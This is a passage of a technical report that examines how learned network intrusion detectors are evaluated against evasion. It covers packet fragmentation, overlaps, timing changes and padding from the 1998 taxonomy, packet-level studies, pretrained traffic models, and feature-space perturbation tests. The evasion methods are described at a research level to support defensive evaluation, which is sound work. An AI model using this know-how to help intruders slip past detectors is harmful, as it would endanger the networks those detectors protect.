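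Kitsune does not reassemble streams, so if the duplicate reaches the target and the attack goes unflagged, the failure lies in the features or the classifier. But Kitsune's parser extracts only arrival times, sizes and addresses. A duplicate that expires before reaching the target would produce the same numbers as one that arrives, so the features can't show whether the target received it. Sending many duplicates may also work against the attacker by making the stream look less like normal traffic.

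**The same traffic under encryption.** In 1998, when few sites needed to analyse encrypted traffic, Ptacek and Newsham mentioned encryption mainly as a possible burden on a detector's processor. Aubard and colleagues now state that an overlap attack on a detector that inspects content requires the original payload to be in plaintext. If the two endpoints encrypt the content of a TCP stream, a detector without the keys can't find an attack in it, whichever version of the overlapping bytes it keeps. The payload classifier fails even if it reassembles the stream perfectly and no one has rearranged the packets. This is a feature failure, because the encrypted bytes contain almost no information about the request.

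Aubard and colleagues note an exception for the messages that are still readable while the endpoints set up encryption. An overlap in these messages could corrupt the detector's record of a certificate or of the encryption methods on offer. A learned detector that uses those details as features could therefore still suffer a reading failure.

Encrypting the content of a TCP stream leaves the IP and TCP headers readable, so fragments still add to a flow's packet count and duplicates still change running averages. If the endpoints encrypt whole IP packets and wrap them in new ones, the detector can no longer see TCP segments or most of the TCP entries in the 1998 list. It can still see the sizes and timings of the outer packets.

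Some organisations decrypt traffic for inspection. A proxy that ends the sender's connection and opens a new one to the target has to reassemble the stream itself, which removes TCP ambiguity. A passive device that only has the keys leaves that ambiguity in place, so overlaps would affect it as much as they affected the products of 1998.

### What the list leaves out

The 1998 list has only one clear timing entry, which is that hosts wait different lengths of time for missing fragments. Slowing a connection creates no ambiguity, so the list omits both that change and its limits, such as the server's timeout in the Slowloris example.

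The taxonomy covers padding only if the target rejects it. It omits extra bytes or packets that the target accepts and the application ignores, although these may be safer for the attacker because they look legitimate. An attacker can also send harmless traffic in separate connections. This does not change the attack's own flow record, but it can change the statistics that detectors such as Kitsune keep about each sender. The taxonomy includes floods in its denial-of-service class, but their purpose is to exhaust the detector's resources.

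The taxonomy partly covers application-layer encodings. The 1998 definitions apply when a detector and a server decode a web address differently, but the nine listed ambiguities all concern IP and TCP. Shellcode mutation, which rewrites the attacker's program, isn't an ambiguity, and it may be harder for a payload classifier to handle than any overlap between packets.

The list also assumes that the attacker doesn't control the target. In the model by Apruzzese and colleagues, the attacker already controls a machine inside the network. If that machine communicates with the attacker's own server, the attacker controls both ends and can change message lengths, encodings and schedules at will. The attacker then has little reason to exploit differences in how the detector and the receiving machine read packets.

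### For and against adoption

The argument for using the taxonomy to test learned detectors is that its attacks are real packets. Every feature therefore comes from traffic that can exist, and a host's own record shows whether the attack arrived. The tester doesn't need access to the model, so the same packets can go to a signature detector, a flow classifier and a payload classifier. Testing is also quick once the suite is written. Ptacek and Newsham could run theirs against a new product in minutes. Real packets also test reassembly, where a fault can cause an operator to miss an attack just as a fault in the model can. Tests that begin with feature vectors can't detect reassembly faults, however good their constraints are.

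The taxonomy's distinctive items test learning the least. For a detector that reassembles content, a conflicting overlap mostly tests the reassembly code. A flow detector doesn't use the conflicting bytes, so the overlap affects it only through packet counts, sizes and timings, which an attacker can change more easily and less conspicuously by ordinary means. Encryption makes the content irrelevant for many other detectors. A flow classifier could pass all 27 tests from 1998 and still miss the same attack carried out more slowly. Ptacek and Newsham wrote that they hadn't intended the suite as a complete evaluation process, even for the signature detectors of the time.

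The objection is stronger for flow detectors than for payload detectors, and it doesn't affect the comparison of the detector with a real host. The tester still has to write the threat model for either kind of detector. For a payload detector on unencrypted traffic, the taxonomy is worth running in full, with reading failures reported separately. For a flow detector, a tester would do better to keep the comparison with a real host, use the few items that change counts without creating ambiguity, and add timing, padding and harmless traffic from elsewhere.

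## What packet-level tests have shown about learned detectors

In 2018, Homoliak, Teknös and colleagues ran a test of roughly this kind on flow features. They attacked real server programs in a laboratory, changed how the attack packets travelled, and checked whether five classifiers still recognised the connections. They published the results in *Improving Network Intrusion Detection Classifiers by Non-payload-Based Exploit-Independent Obfuscations*, cited earlier for its criticism of normalisers. The targets and models are dated, so the detection rates are now mainly of historical interest, but later work supports some of the pattern in them.

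### Attacks that still worked

Homoliak and colleagues chose six services with known vulnerabilities, including the Apache Tomcat web server, the PostgreSQL database and the file-sharing program Samba, and ran them on virtual machines. A successful attack opened a command line on the victim's machine, where the simulated attacker issued about ten commands and read some files. The team first recorded unmodified attacks, then repeated them while delaying, dropping, damaging, duplicating or reordering packets, or while limiting packet size, which they call fragmentation. They used 17 variants, including different strengths of these changes and some combinations.

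The team discarded runs in which a variant made the attack fail, so every altered attack in the data worked against a real server. A problem-space test needs this evidence that the changes preserved the attack's semantics. But the team didn't search for the changes that would best fool each classifier. The results show how disturbed traffic affects the classifiers, and an attacker who adapts to the detector might do better.

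The final dataset has 11,445 TCP connections: 162 plain attacks, 478 altered attacks and 10,805 connections labelled legitimate. Most of the legitimate ones came from a university campus network, after the team removed any that triggered a serious alert from Snort or Suricata. Another 2,252, about a fifth, came from password guessing that was part of an attack. The team labelled these legitimate partly because failed logins also occur in normal use, so the detection rates cover only the break-in that followed.

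Each service had between 12 and 61 plain attacks. The services were already old, because vulnerable copies of newer software are hard to obtain. The team also removed features such as addresses, ports and time-to-live values, which could have let a classifier recognise the laboratory instead of the attack.

### What the classifiers missed

The five classifiers were all shallow models. A decision tree applies a series of tests to feature values, logistic regression adds up weighted features, and a support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates the two classes. The other two classifiers were versions of naive Bayes, which combines the probabilities of the individual feature values. One version assumes each feature follows a bell curve, and the other estimates the curve from the data.

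The researchers first trained each classifier on plain attacks and legitimate traffic, then tested it on the altered attacks. Later they added altered attacks to the training data, once with the original features and once after repeating feature selection. The table gives detection rates as percentages.

| Classifier | Plain attacks | Altered attacks | All attacks | All attacks, retrained on the same features | All attacks, retrained on new features |
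|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 82.7 | 15.9 | 26.3 | 80.3 | 99.5 |
| Decision tree | 95.7 | 36.6 | 52.0 | 67.3 | 98.4 |
| Naive Bayes, estimated curve | 98.2 | 52.3 | 64.4 | 93.3 | 98.8 |
| Logistic regression | 71.0 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 74.7 | 97.5 |
| Naive Bayes, bell curve | 97.5 | 81.8 | 86.1 | 60.3 | 98.6 |

The drop in detection rate ranged from 7.8 percentage points for logistic regression to 66.8 for the support vector machine. The three more flexible models lost the most, which Homoliak and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The smaller drops for the other two models make them look more robust than they were, because logistic regression had already missed 29% of the unmodified attacks and Gaussian naive Bayes flagged 8.1% of legitimate connections.

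The miss rates behind the averages also varied widely between services. Logistic regression missed 94% of the altered attacks on Tomcat and none of those on PostgreSQL. The support vector machine missed every altered attack on three of the six services. Overall, detection was weakest on Tomcat. According to Homoliak and colleagues, packet sizes varied very little in the unaltered attacks on Tomcat, and the alterations made them vary more, as they do in legitimate traffic.

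Much of the gain in the last column depended on choosing new features as well as retraining. The decision tree improved from 52% to 67% when the team retrained it on its existing features, and to 98% when they also changed them, so that model's failure lay largely in its features. The team selected the new features using the whole dataset, including connections later used for testing, so the rates in the last column are probably somewhat too high.

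Retraining also raised the false alarm rate for four of the five classifiers. With new features, the support vector machine's rate went from 0.01% to 0.13%, and the rate for naive Bayes with an estimated curve went from 0.02% to 0.99%. Homoliak and colleagues call the deterioration slight. On a network with a million legitimate connections a day, it would mean about 1,300 false alarms instead of 100 for the first model and 9,900 instead of 200 for the second. (With 10,805 legitimate connections in the data, 0.01% is a single connection, so these ratios are very rough.)

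### The technique that retraining did not cover

In the retraining experiment, the team assigned connections to training and test data at random, so the training data usually included attacks altered in the same way as those in the test data. To see how classifiers would handle an unfamiliar technique, the team removed all attacks altered by one technique from the training data and tested only on those attacks.

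| Technique left out of training | Attacks tested | Average detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 80 | 99.8% |
| Reordering | 54 | 98.9% |
| Loss | 30 | 98.7% |
| Duplication | 30 | 98.7% |
| Combinations | 96 | 97.9% |
| Damage | 80 | 97.8% |
| Fragmentation | 108 | 81.3% |

For fragmentation, the rate ranged from 61% for the support vector machine to 94% for logistic regression. The support vector machine had been the best of the five after ordinary retraining. The test data contained only attacks, so the false alarm rate could not be measured.

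Homoliak and colleagues attribute the exception to the features, most of which depend on packet length. At least eight of the 13 features they selected for naive Bayes with an estimated curve are computed from packet sizes, including the mean size of incoming packets and the standard deviation of outgoing ones. If a connection alternates between packets of 1,200 and 200 bytes, the mean is 700 bytes and the standard deviation is 500. Delaying the packets changes neither number. Limiting packets to 400 bytes splits each large packet into three, which lowers the mean to 350 bytes and the standard deviation to about 87. A classifier trained on the original sizes then receives values far from any in its training data.

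A finer version of the test fits this explanation. When the team left just one of the four fragmentation settings out of training at a time, average detection stayed above 93% for three of the settings but dropped to 65% for the one with the smallest packets, where the classifiers had to extrapolate beyond the sizes in their training data.

But part of the contrast may come from the test's design. When the team left a single technique out of the training data, they kept the variants that combined several techniques. Those combinations included delay, loss, damage, reordering and sometimes duplication, but never fragmentation. Fragmentation was therefore the only technique completely absent from training when it was left out, and the rates above 97% for the others may overstate how well the classifiers handle techniques they have not seen. The feature selection had also used attacks from every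 technique, including fragmentation.

More recent work also suggests that packet sizes carry much of the information. Sharma, Saini and Behl (2026), in *The Split Protocol Decides the Result*, tested a learned classifier that identifies the type of application behind encrypted traffic. On the dataset where it did best, it scored about the same as a simpler tree-based model given only twenty packet sizes. Because the task is different, this result doesn't settle how much of the 2018 gap came from the features.

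### Retraining as an approximate normaliser

Homoliak and colleagues also interpret retraining as a substitute for normalisation. Plain attacks resemble traffic that a perfect normaliser has cleaned, and altered attacks resemble uncleaned traffic. Because a classifier trained on both recognises both, they suggest that a site could omit the normaliser and use training data to approximate its effect. This would also remove the risk of an attacker exhausting the normaliser's memory or processor.

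The argument assumes an ideal normaliser that removes every effect of the alterations. The 2001 design described earlier falls well short of that, since it leaves timing largely unchanged. It probably wouldn't undo the fragmentation in this study either. The team limited the packet size on the attacker's machine, and TCP normally responds to such a limit by making smaller segments, which a normaliser forwards unchanged. Retraining can therefore help against delays and small segments where a normaliser does not.

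Retraining compares much less favourably with normalisation for ambiguous packets. A normaliser applies the same rule to every overlap with conflicting data, whether or not anyone has recorded a similar one. A retrained classifier has only its examples, and the fragmentation result shows how it can fail when they don't include the right kind. The 2018 study can't show how well retraining would work on conflicting overlaps, because none of its variants created them. The closest variants used damaged packets, which the target discards but the feature extractor may still count. The omission matters because Aubard and colleagues found that current detectors still misread some overlaps. Homoliak and colleagues planned experiments with existing normalisers but reported none.

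### Attackers who adapt

In 2021, Han and colleagues tested an attacker who changed traffic specifically to evade a learned detector. They ran Kitsune on six sets of attack traffic. After the changes, Kitsune missed more than 97% of the malicious packets it had originally flagged in three of the sets. The lowest figure was 56%, for a distributed flood whose original anomaly scores were many orders of magnitude higher than those of the other sets. When they replayed the altered traffic in a testbed, the attacks still worked, although some floods lost bandwidth.

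The choice of features also made a large difference here. With Kitsune's running statistics as input, Kitsune's group of autoencoders missed 99% of the botnet packets it had previously flagged, but with flow statistics it missed only 39%. Knowing the features helped the attacker much more with port scanning than with botnet traffic. Against Kitsune, an attacker with full knowledge of the features hid 98% of the port-scanning packets and one with no knowledge hid 36%, while the figures for botnet packets were 99% and 83%.

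In Han and colleagues' tests, retraining had a small and inconsistent benefit, much less than in the 2018 study. They explain that retraining leaves the vulnerable features in place for an attacker to exploit. Removing the most vulnerable fifth of the features worked better. It cut the share of hidden attack traffic by more than half in most cases, while detection performance on the original traffic changed by no more than about 5%. In both studies, changing the features helped more than retraining on the old ones, at least for most of the classifiers.

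Han and colleagues also report that older methods for evading signature detectors had almost no effect on these detectors, because the methods focus on payloads. They therefore left those methods out of their main comparison and give no detection rate for them. But they included random duplication of traffic, which resembles one of the alterations from 2018. It hid less than 3% of the botnet traffic from each of 12 combinations of features and classifier, but up to 30% of the flood traffic. Neither finding applies to detectors that read payloads, which Han and colleagues excluded.

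The most successful recent study of this kind, *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), reports an average success rate above 96.65% against six learned detectors.

Changing only the timing of packets is sometimes enough to evade a learned detector. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) changed the arrival times of stored packets, recalculated the features, and tested three classifiers (a random forest, boosted decision trees and a small neural network) on 14 categories of attack against industrial devices. In one category of slow denial-of-service attacks, between 85% and 96% of the time windows that a classifier had flagged no longer counted as detected. In four other categories, including scanning and password guessing, the figure was below 2%, so an average over all categories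 would hide the difference.

The detectors summarise traffic in fixed time windows, and a window with no packets left in it produces no record. The main figures include these empty windows as successes for the attacker, so Ennaji and colleagues also calculated figures for only the windows that still existed. A more serious limitation is that they changed timestamps in a recording and never sent the altered traffic to a server. The strongest results are for slow attacks that hold connections open. A check on a real server would matter most for these attacks because their effect depends on timing, as the Slowloris example showed.

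### Odd packets as evidence

A detector could also look for the alterations themselves, whatever attack they hide. Chen and Jia (2025), in *Network evasion detection with Bi-LSTM model*, trained a neural network to recognise eight packet-level techniques, including fragmentation, splitting into segments, unusual header options and extra packets mixed into the stream. The network reads a short sequence of packets both forwards and backwards, so it can use later packets to interpret earlier ones. Its inputs include several conditions from the 1998 taxonomy, such as how far a segment overlaps the previous one and whether its checksum is correct.

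The network correctly classified 97.0% of about 45,000 test sequences by technique. Its accuracy averaged about 96% across techniques, ranging from 90% to 100%. In about 60% of its mistakes, it wrongly assigned the sequence to the class for unusual TCP options.

However, the network has not been tested as a detector. Chen and Jia applied the techniques to normal flows, and every test sequence belonged to one of the eight classes, none of which was for unaltered traffic. The network therefore had to assign a technique to any sequence it received, and the study reports no false alarm rate. That rate is critical for this approach, as it is for Zeek's alerts about inconsistent retransmissions.

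Chen and Jia also divided their sequences between training and test data at random. *Individual Packet Features are a Risk to Model Generalisation* (2024) explains why this can mislead. Packets from one flow share many values, and a random division puts some in the training data and others in the test data, so a model can score well by recognising the flow. On one collection of mobile traffic, Sharma and colleagues measured a score of 0.992 out of 1 with a random division, and 0.567 when they kept all flows from one recording on the same side. On a second collection, the random division made no difference, but testing only on servers absent from training lowered the score by 0.192. It isn't clear how much a stricter division would lower Chen and Jia's 97%, since they left out addresses and ports but may have taken related sequences from the same flows.

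An earlier system, described in *You Do (Not) Belong Here* (2020), doesn't need examples of each technique. Its model is trained only on normal traffic and learns which packets usually occur in which context. It flags packets that break the pattern, aiming to catch those that an inspection device and an endpoint treat differently. In principle, it can catch techniques that nobody has catalogued, and it doesn't require a list of the operating systems on the network. Like other detectors trained on normal traffic, it can flag rare but harmless packets and miss harmful ones that fit the usual pattern.

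Looking for odd packets works best against conflicting overlaps. It does little against a slow connection or a stream of moderately small segments, because ordinary connections look like that too.

### Deep and pretrained traffic models

Few researchers have run packet-level tests on the newest models, which are pretrained. These models first learn general patterns from a large amount of unlabelled traffic, and their users then fit them to a particular task with fewer labelled examples. There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that sends rearranged attack packets to a real host and reports how many of the attacks a pretrained model detects.

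Some tests don't change real packets. In *PLAA*, You, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generate a description of each packet (its header length, payload length, time gap and flags) and calculate the flow's features from these descriptions. They report an average success rate of 92.78% against deep detectors. Their method avoids many impossible feature vectors, since a total and a mean calculated from the same list of packets will agree. But they treat an attack as still working if it meets requirements such as a high or low packet rate, which is weaker evidence than a response from a server. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) studied detectors based on large language models by adding random noise to the features that a remote attacker can modify, so the test involved no packets.

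Other researchers change the traffic but study tasks other than intrusion detection. *NetGuise* (2026) pads and delays packets, within limits on packet size, bandwidth and delay, to test classifiers that identify encrypted traffic from the start of a flow. It describes itself as the first systematic test of such classifiers under realistic packet-level constraints. If so, systematic tests of even simple changes like padding and delay are new to this area. *Adversarial Pre-Padding* (2025), which aims to protect users from surveillance, reports that padding lowered the accuracy of transformer-based classifiers from 99% to as low as 25.68%.

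Privacy research also provides the closest recent parallel to the 1998 techniques. *Defending against Traffic Analysis Attacks with Flexible In-Network Obfuscation* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined fragmentation with inserted packets that expire before they reach the receiver. An eavesdropper counts packets that the receiver never gets, which is insertion in the 1998 sense. The combination reduced the accuracy of traffic analysis by up to 95.89%. The result shows that this mismatch can still mislead a learned model, but the model was inferring users' activity from harmless traffic. An attack detector might treat the extra packets as suspicious.

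One test, in *Tracing the Chain* (2026), covers a deep-learning detector that looks for attackers who route their connections through a series of compromised machines. The test adds random delays of different strengths and dummy packets with sizes drawn from the original flow. Both changes are realistic for the protocol involved, and neither creates ambiguity, so the test resembles the one this report recommends for flow detectors.

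Researchers have tested pretrained models mostly by changing bytes. *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis* (2025) tests four, including ET-BERT and TrafficFormer. Changing the bytes that mattered most to a model lowered its score more than changing random ones, and training on changed samples kept the score above 0.84 out of 1 throughout. *RepTC* (2026) reports similar results for compact models suited to small devices. Inserting bytes at packet boundaries lowered their scores, and random bytes did so more than zeros. Retraining recovered much of the loss but somewhat lowered scores on unchanged traffic. These tests show that the models are sensitive to their input, but a changed byte in a header or an encrypted payload can make a packet useless to its receiver, and the scores don't measure whether it did.

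Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Network Foundation Models*, tested how changing a flow's header fields or payload affects its internal representation in four pretrained models. They compared the representations before and after each change, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Replacing the payload lowered the score to 0.18 for YaTC, 0.48 for ET-BERT and 0.62 for NetMamba, but only to 0.99 for netFound. Most header changes had little effect. The clearest exception was replacing the sequence and acknowledgement numbers, which lowered YaTC's score to 0.61.

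That exception matters for packet-level tests because sequence numbers determine where each segment belongs and whether two segments overlap. YaTC might therefore react to rearranged segments, although the target would usually reject a segment with a random sequence number. ET-BERT ignores headers, so its input doesn't show whether two segments overlap, and preprocessing has to resolve any conflict between them. These findings don't show how many attacks either model would miss, because the size of a change in a model's internal representation doesn't determine whether its final decision changes.

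The dependence on payloads also makes these models harder to test on current traffic. Sharma and colleagues left ET-BERT and similar models out of their comparison because the models need payload bytes. QUIC, a common encrypted protocol, doesn't expose those bytes, and the team's records didn't contain them.

In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to guarantee that a model's output stays the same for any change within stated limits. Their method applies to many kinds of model, and the published materials cover the pretrained YaTC and TrafficFormer as well as Kitsune. The guarantee covers even unforeseen attacks, provided that they stay within the limits. Yan and colleagues consider longer packets, delays and added dummy packets, the changes that matter most for flow features. A stable output does not solve the problem of two segments with conflicting data, because the detector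 and the target could still read different bytes.

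## Whether perturbing features can stand in for changing traffic

In most of the attack scenarios that Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed, researchers changed a detector's features directly rather than the traffic. Many still do, mainly because it is fast. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues timed both approaches on Windows malware in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022). A standard attack on the features took 0.002 seconds per example, while a tool that rewrites the malware file and runs it to check that it still works took 45 seconds.

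Feature-space tests are also easy to repeat and compare. Software libraries include the common attacks, and a tester can give the same altered vectors to many models. In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) used one neural network to generate about 205,000 altered test records and compared 15 detectors on them. Doing the same with packets would require altering and replaying a very large amount of traffic.

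### The sufficiency argument

*Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* makes a stronger case, which is that testing features also covers attacks on traffic. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. A classifier receives only features, so a change to the traffic can affect it only by changing them.
2. Every successful attack with real packets is therefore also a successful change to the features.
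3. If such a change exists, the feature-space test will find it.
4. A model that passes the test therefore resists attacks with real packets.

The paper states the first two steps and the conclusion but not the third step, on which the argument depends. The first step is true of any detector that classifies feature vectors, and the second is the necessary condition that Pierazzi and colleagues proved. The third holds only if the changes the test permits include everything real traffic can produce and the search finds a working change whenever one exists.

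The paper's own experiment falls short on both. It tested five neural networks, with one to five hidden layers, trained on 78 flow features. The attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every feature once by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction most increases the model's error. At ε = 0.1, the detection rate fell from about 100% to 70% for the network with one hidden layer and to zero for the network with five. This is reasonable evidence that the deeper networks were more sensitive to FGSM, but it doesn't show that the network with one hidden layer would catch 70% of attacks after an attacker had rearranged the packets.

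FGSM takes a single step, so it can miss changes that a longer search would find. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* compares it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps within the same limit. At ε = 0.01, a convolutional network kept 95.5% accuracy under FGSM but 85.4% under PGD, and a recurrent network kept 85.0% and 68.6%, respectively. A better search would find more of the changes within the limit, but it would still miss those outside it.

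### What a small distance permits

Most of these tests limit how far each feature can move. Even a tiny change to one feature can make the traffic invalid by breaking its relation to the others. Such a limit therefore doesn't maintain the traffic's semantic validity, contrary to what *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) states.

If the packet counts in the training data have a standard deviation of 50, and the tester standardises the features so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a limit of ε = 0.1 allows the count to change by at most five packets. An attacker can split three packets into 30 and still deliver the same data to the target, but the test excludes this change because it adds 27 packets. The same limit allows the tester to add five packets to a flow while reducing its total header bytes, which is impossible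 in real traffic because every TCP packet adds at least 40 bytes of headers.

Leaving out real flows makes a model look more robust than it is, while counting impossible vectors as successful attacks makes it look less robust. The tester can't tell from the result which error is larger, so the measured detection rate is neither a best case nor a worst case for real traffic. Raising ε would include more real flows but also more impossible vectors.

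Real changes to traffic tend to affect many features at once. In *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2024) reviewed published attacks and listed which of a dataset's 88 features each could alter. Padding packets could alter 11 of them, while an attack that split packets, changed their timing and added dummy packets could alter 36. The lists are based on the researchers' knowledge of the field rather than measurements, so they don't show how much each feature would change. But elShehaby and Matrawy argue that the changes can be much larger than in image attacks, because altered traffic only has to have the same effect as the original, whereas an altered image has to look almost the same.

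That point counts against their own version of the sufficiency argument. They arrange attacks in four nested levels:

- any change to the features
- changes to the features that respect the constraints between them
- changes to the traffic that keep the network working
- changes to the traffic that also keep the attack working

They reason that a defence at one level implicitly protects against the levels inside it. This would be right if the outer levels did not limit the size of changes. With a small limit, large changes to real traffic fall outside the first two levels, so the levels no longer nest.

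*Categorical Robustness Assessment* claims that an attacker with full knowledge of the model gives an upper bound on its vulnerability. This claim has a similar problem, because knowing the model doesn't determine how much an attacker can change. An attacker who knows nothing about the classifier but can triple the packet count may succeed where one with full knowledge fails because they can move each feature by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

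### Tests that use only features

*Categorical Robustness Assessment*, published in June 2026, is inconsistent about whether perturbing features can stand in for changing traffic. It describes the changes its method makes, of up to 0.1, as modest adjustments to timing, sizes or counts that an attacker could plausibly make, but it lists as a limitation that all FGSM and PGD attacks "will still result in broken network packet samples".

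The concession is probably closer to the truth, because the 30 features include each flow's identifier, ports, protocol and timestamp. The researchers converted identifiers and protocols to whole numbers. If a million flow identifiers were numbered in order, their standard deviation would be about 289,000, so moving one by 0.01 standard deviations would turn it into an identifier about 2,900 places away. That doesn't correspond to any adjustment of timing, size or count.

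This makes the main finding hard to interpret. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was 99.98% accurate on unaltered records. At ε = 0.01 its accuracy fell to 26.8%, while the convolutional network's was 95.5%. The researchers attribute the forest's drop to the sharp thresholds in decision trees. They may be right, but a forest that had learned thresholds on identifiers or timestamps would lose accuracy in the same way, and an attacker might gain little from that weakness by rearranging packets. The researchers nevertheless recommend convolutional networks for production use, which would be better supported if the same ranking held on altered traffic.

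Alatawi is more careful and describes the evaluation as an analysis of feature-level robustness, not of whether packets could carry out the attacks. The best defence in that comparison, an ensemble trained to sort records into normal traffic, ordinary attacks and altered attacks, reduced the average attack success rate to 3%. A second classifier then identified which of eight methods had produced an altered record with 97% accuracy, and made almost no mistakes on FGSM or PGD.

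The second result raises a doubt about the first because it shows that the methods leave recognisable traces. Alatawi leaves attacks that respect protocol constraints to future work, so some of those traces may be arithmetic errors, such as a mean that doesn't match its total. A detector could do well in this test by learning to spot such errors, which never occur in features computed correctly from real packets. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a simple version of this problem in text classification. A proofreading tool filtered out 87.4% of the successful adversarial examples made by swapping characters, but only 7.3% of those made by substituting synonyms.

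### Building constraints into the features

Some researchers keep the speed of feature-space testing but restrict the changes. FENCE, an attack that Dyrmishi and colleagues used on botnet detectors, groups related features into families. It finds the feature with the steepest gradient, changes it, and recalculates the rest of its family to match. All of FENCE's altered records satisfied the constraints the team checked, while none of PGD's did.

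Vitorino, Oliveira and Praça proposed another such method, adaptative perturbation patterns, in 2022. elShehaby and Matrawy list it among attacks on traffic, but they describe it as changing flow attributes, such as duration, packet rate and the average gap between packets. A tester would still have to find packets that produce the new values and check that the attack works.

elShehaby and Matrawy's own proposal is a defence. Their perturb-ability score estimates how easily an attacker could change a feature by altering traffic, so that a defender can remove or mask the easiest ones. It combines five components:

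| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| Is the feature essential to the connection, such as an address, port or protocol? | 0 if so, otherwise 1 |
| How many values can it take? | From 0.5 for two values to 1 for more than 255 |
| How many other features, $n$, is it correlated with? | $0.5 + 0.5/2^{n}$ |
| Can the attacker reach it? | 1 if so, 0.5 if only through several other features, 0 if not |
| Does changing it mean altering the whole flow, as with a mean? | 0.5 if so, otherwise 1 |

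The score is the geometric mean of its five components, so it is zero if any component is zero. Suppose the longest gap between packets from the client is correlated with three other features. Its third component is then 0.5625 and the others are 1, so it scores about 0.89, above the 0.87 threshold for features that are easy to change. With the same number of correlations, the mean gap has the same third component but 0.5 for the last, so it scores about 0.78.

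On two public datasets, keeping only the features with a score of zero barely affected detection. elShehaby and Matrawy then tried the defence on real packet recordings, using an attack by Apruzzese and colleagues that adds a little padding. Before the defence, padded UDP packets evaded two of the four models in nearly 40% of attempts. Afterwards the attack never succeeded, which was almost inevitable because the defence had removed or masked the features that padding changes. The result confirms that the score identifies those features, but it is only a weak test of the remaining ones.

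Some of the remaining features may be easier to change than a score of zero suggests. A botnet operator who controls both ends of a connection can choose another port or rent a server in another country. The small loss in detection may also be partly due to the datasets. The retained features included the destination's region and the application implied by its port, which could help a model recognise a laboratory set-up. Homoliak and colleagues removed addresses and ports for that reason. Li found a clear loss of accuracy after removing every feature that depended on the attacker.

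### Training on impossible examples

Altered features might still be useful for training even if they are a poor measure of robustness. Two older studies tested this by training models to resist feature changes that take little compute, then attacking the models with more realistic changes.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) studied detectors of malicious PDF files in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. Their main attack, EvadeML, repeatedly inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a file, then runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it is still malicious. They measured robustness as the share of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML found no version that evaded the detector and was still malicious.

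| Detector | No hardening | Trained on feature changes | Trained on feature changes, conserved features fixed | Trained on EvadeML's files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013, which uses file structure | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost, which uses file structure | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, which uses content and metadata | 2% | 100% | Not applicable | 96% |

For the two structural detectors, training on feature changes helped but left a large gap. For PDFRate, it worked slightly better than training on real files, but it also made the detector less accurate on ordinary files when the permitted false alarm rate was low. The success of training on feature changes can therefore depend on the feature set, even when the attack and file type are the same.

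Tong and colleagues closed most of the gap using conserved features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious function. An example is the presence of the object that holds the malicious script. They found only eight such features among SL2013's 6,087. Forbidding the feature-space attack from changing those eight during training raised robustness from 62% to 87%.

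Detectors hardened by training on EvadeML's real files did badly against several other attacks. One of these, MalGAN, which only adds features to a malicious file, defeated most of them every time. The detectors trained on feature changes with conserved features held fixed resisted MalGAN completely. A realistic attack explores only the changes its designers thought of, while a feature-space attack can cover a wider range, including some that a later attacker might use. This wider coverage seems to be the best argument for keeping feature-space methods in training.

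Conserved features are harder to apply to network flows. Tong and colleagues defined them only for binary features, and suggest that meaningful ones may be harder to find among continuous features. Most flow statistics are counts, sizes and times. An attacker can change the number of packets without stopping the attack, but perhaps cannot reduce it below some minimum, so the useful constraint would be a range that depends on the attack and the target.

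Dyrmishi and colleagues compared three tasks. The table shows the share of realistically altered examples that each model still classified correctly. It includes one of the three botnet datasets and one of the three text datasets.

| Task and realistic attack | No hardening | Hardened with unrealistic examples | Hardened with realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (Neris), FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
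| Offensive tweets, TextFooler | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| Windows malware, AIMED | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

The unrealistic examples gave complete protection for botnet traffic, partial protection for text and almost none for malware. Generating four times as many didn't help with text or malware. Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by how closely the unrealistic attack resembled the realistic one. In the botnet data, PGD and FENCE moved the features in similar directions and made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443. In the malware data, the directions were much less similar, and the realistic attack moved examples much further.

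The botnet result is limited evidence for intrusion detection because FENCE also changes features, not traffic. Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no attack on botnet traffic itself that they could use instead. They showed that training on unconstrained feature changes can protect against constrained ones, which leaves open whether it protects against altered packets. The malware experiment gives reason for doubt. It included a second feature-space attack that satisfied every constraint the team had written down, yet training on its examples left the model slightly worse against real altered files, at 75.8%.

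### When a feature-space result is informative

A feature-space test can compare how sensitive several models are to the same numerical changes and show which features a model relies on. In the botnet experiment, it pointed to the number of bytes sent from port 443. A tester can then ask whether an attacker could change that number and, if so, build the traffic and try it. When altered vectors that fool the model are used only to suggest what traffic to try, it doesn't matter much if many of them turn out to be impossible to produce with real traffic.

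Using the test to rule out attacks requires more evidence. The tester could alter a sample of real attack flows, confirm that the attacks still work, extract the features and count how many flows fall within the test's limit. If 120 of 200 altered flows fall outside it, passing the test provides no assurance about those 120. For the other 80, the assurance depends on whether the search was exhaustive, as Zaro's was for decision trees. The sample also covers only the kinds of alteration the tester tried.

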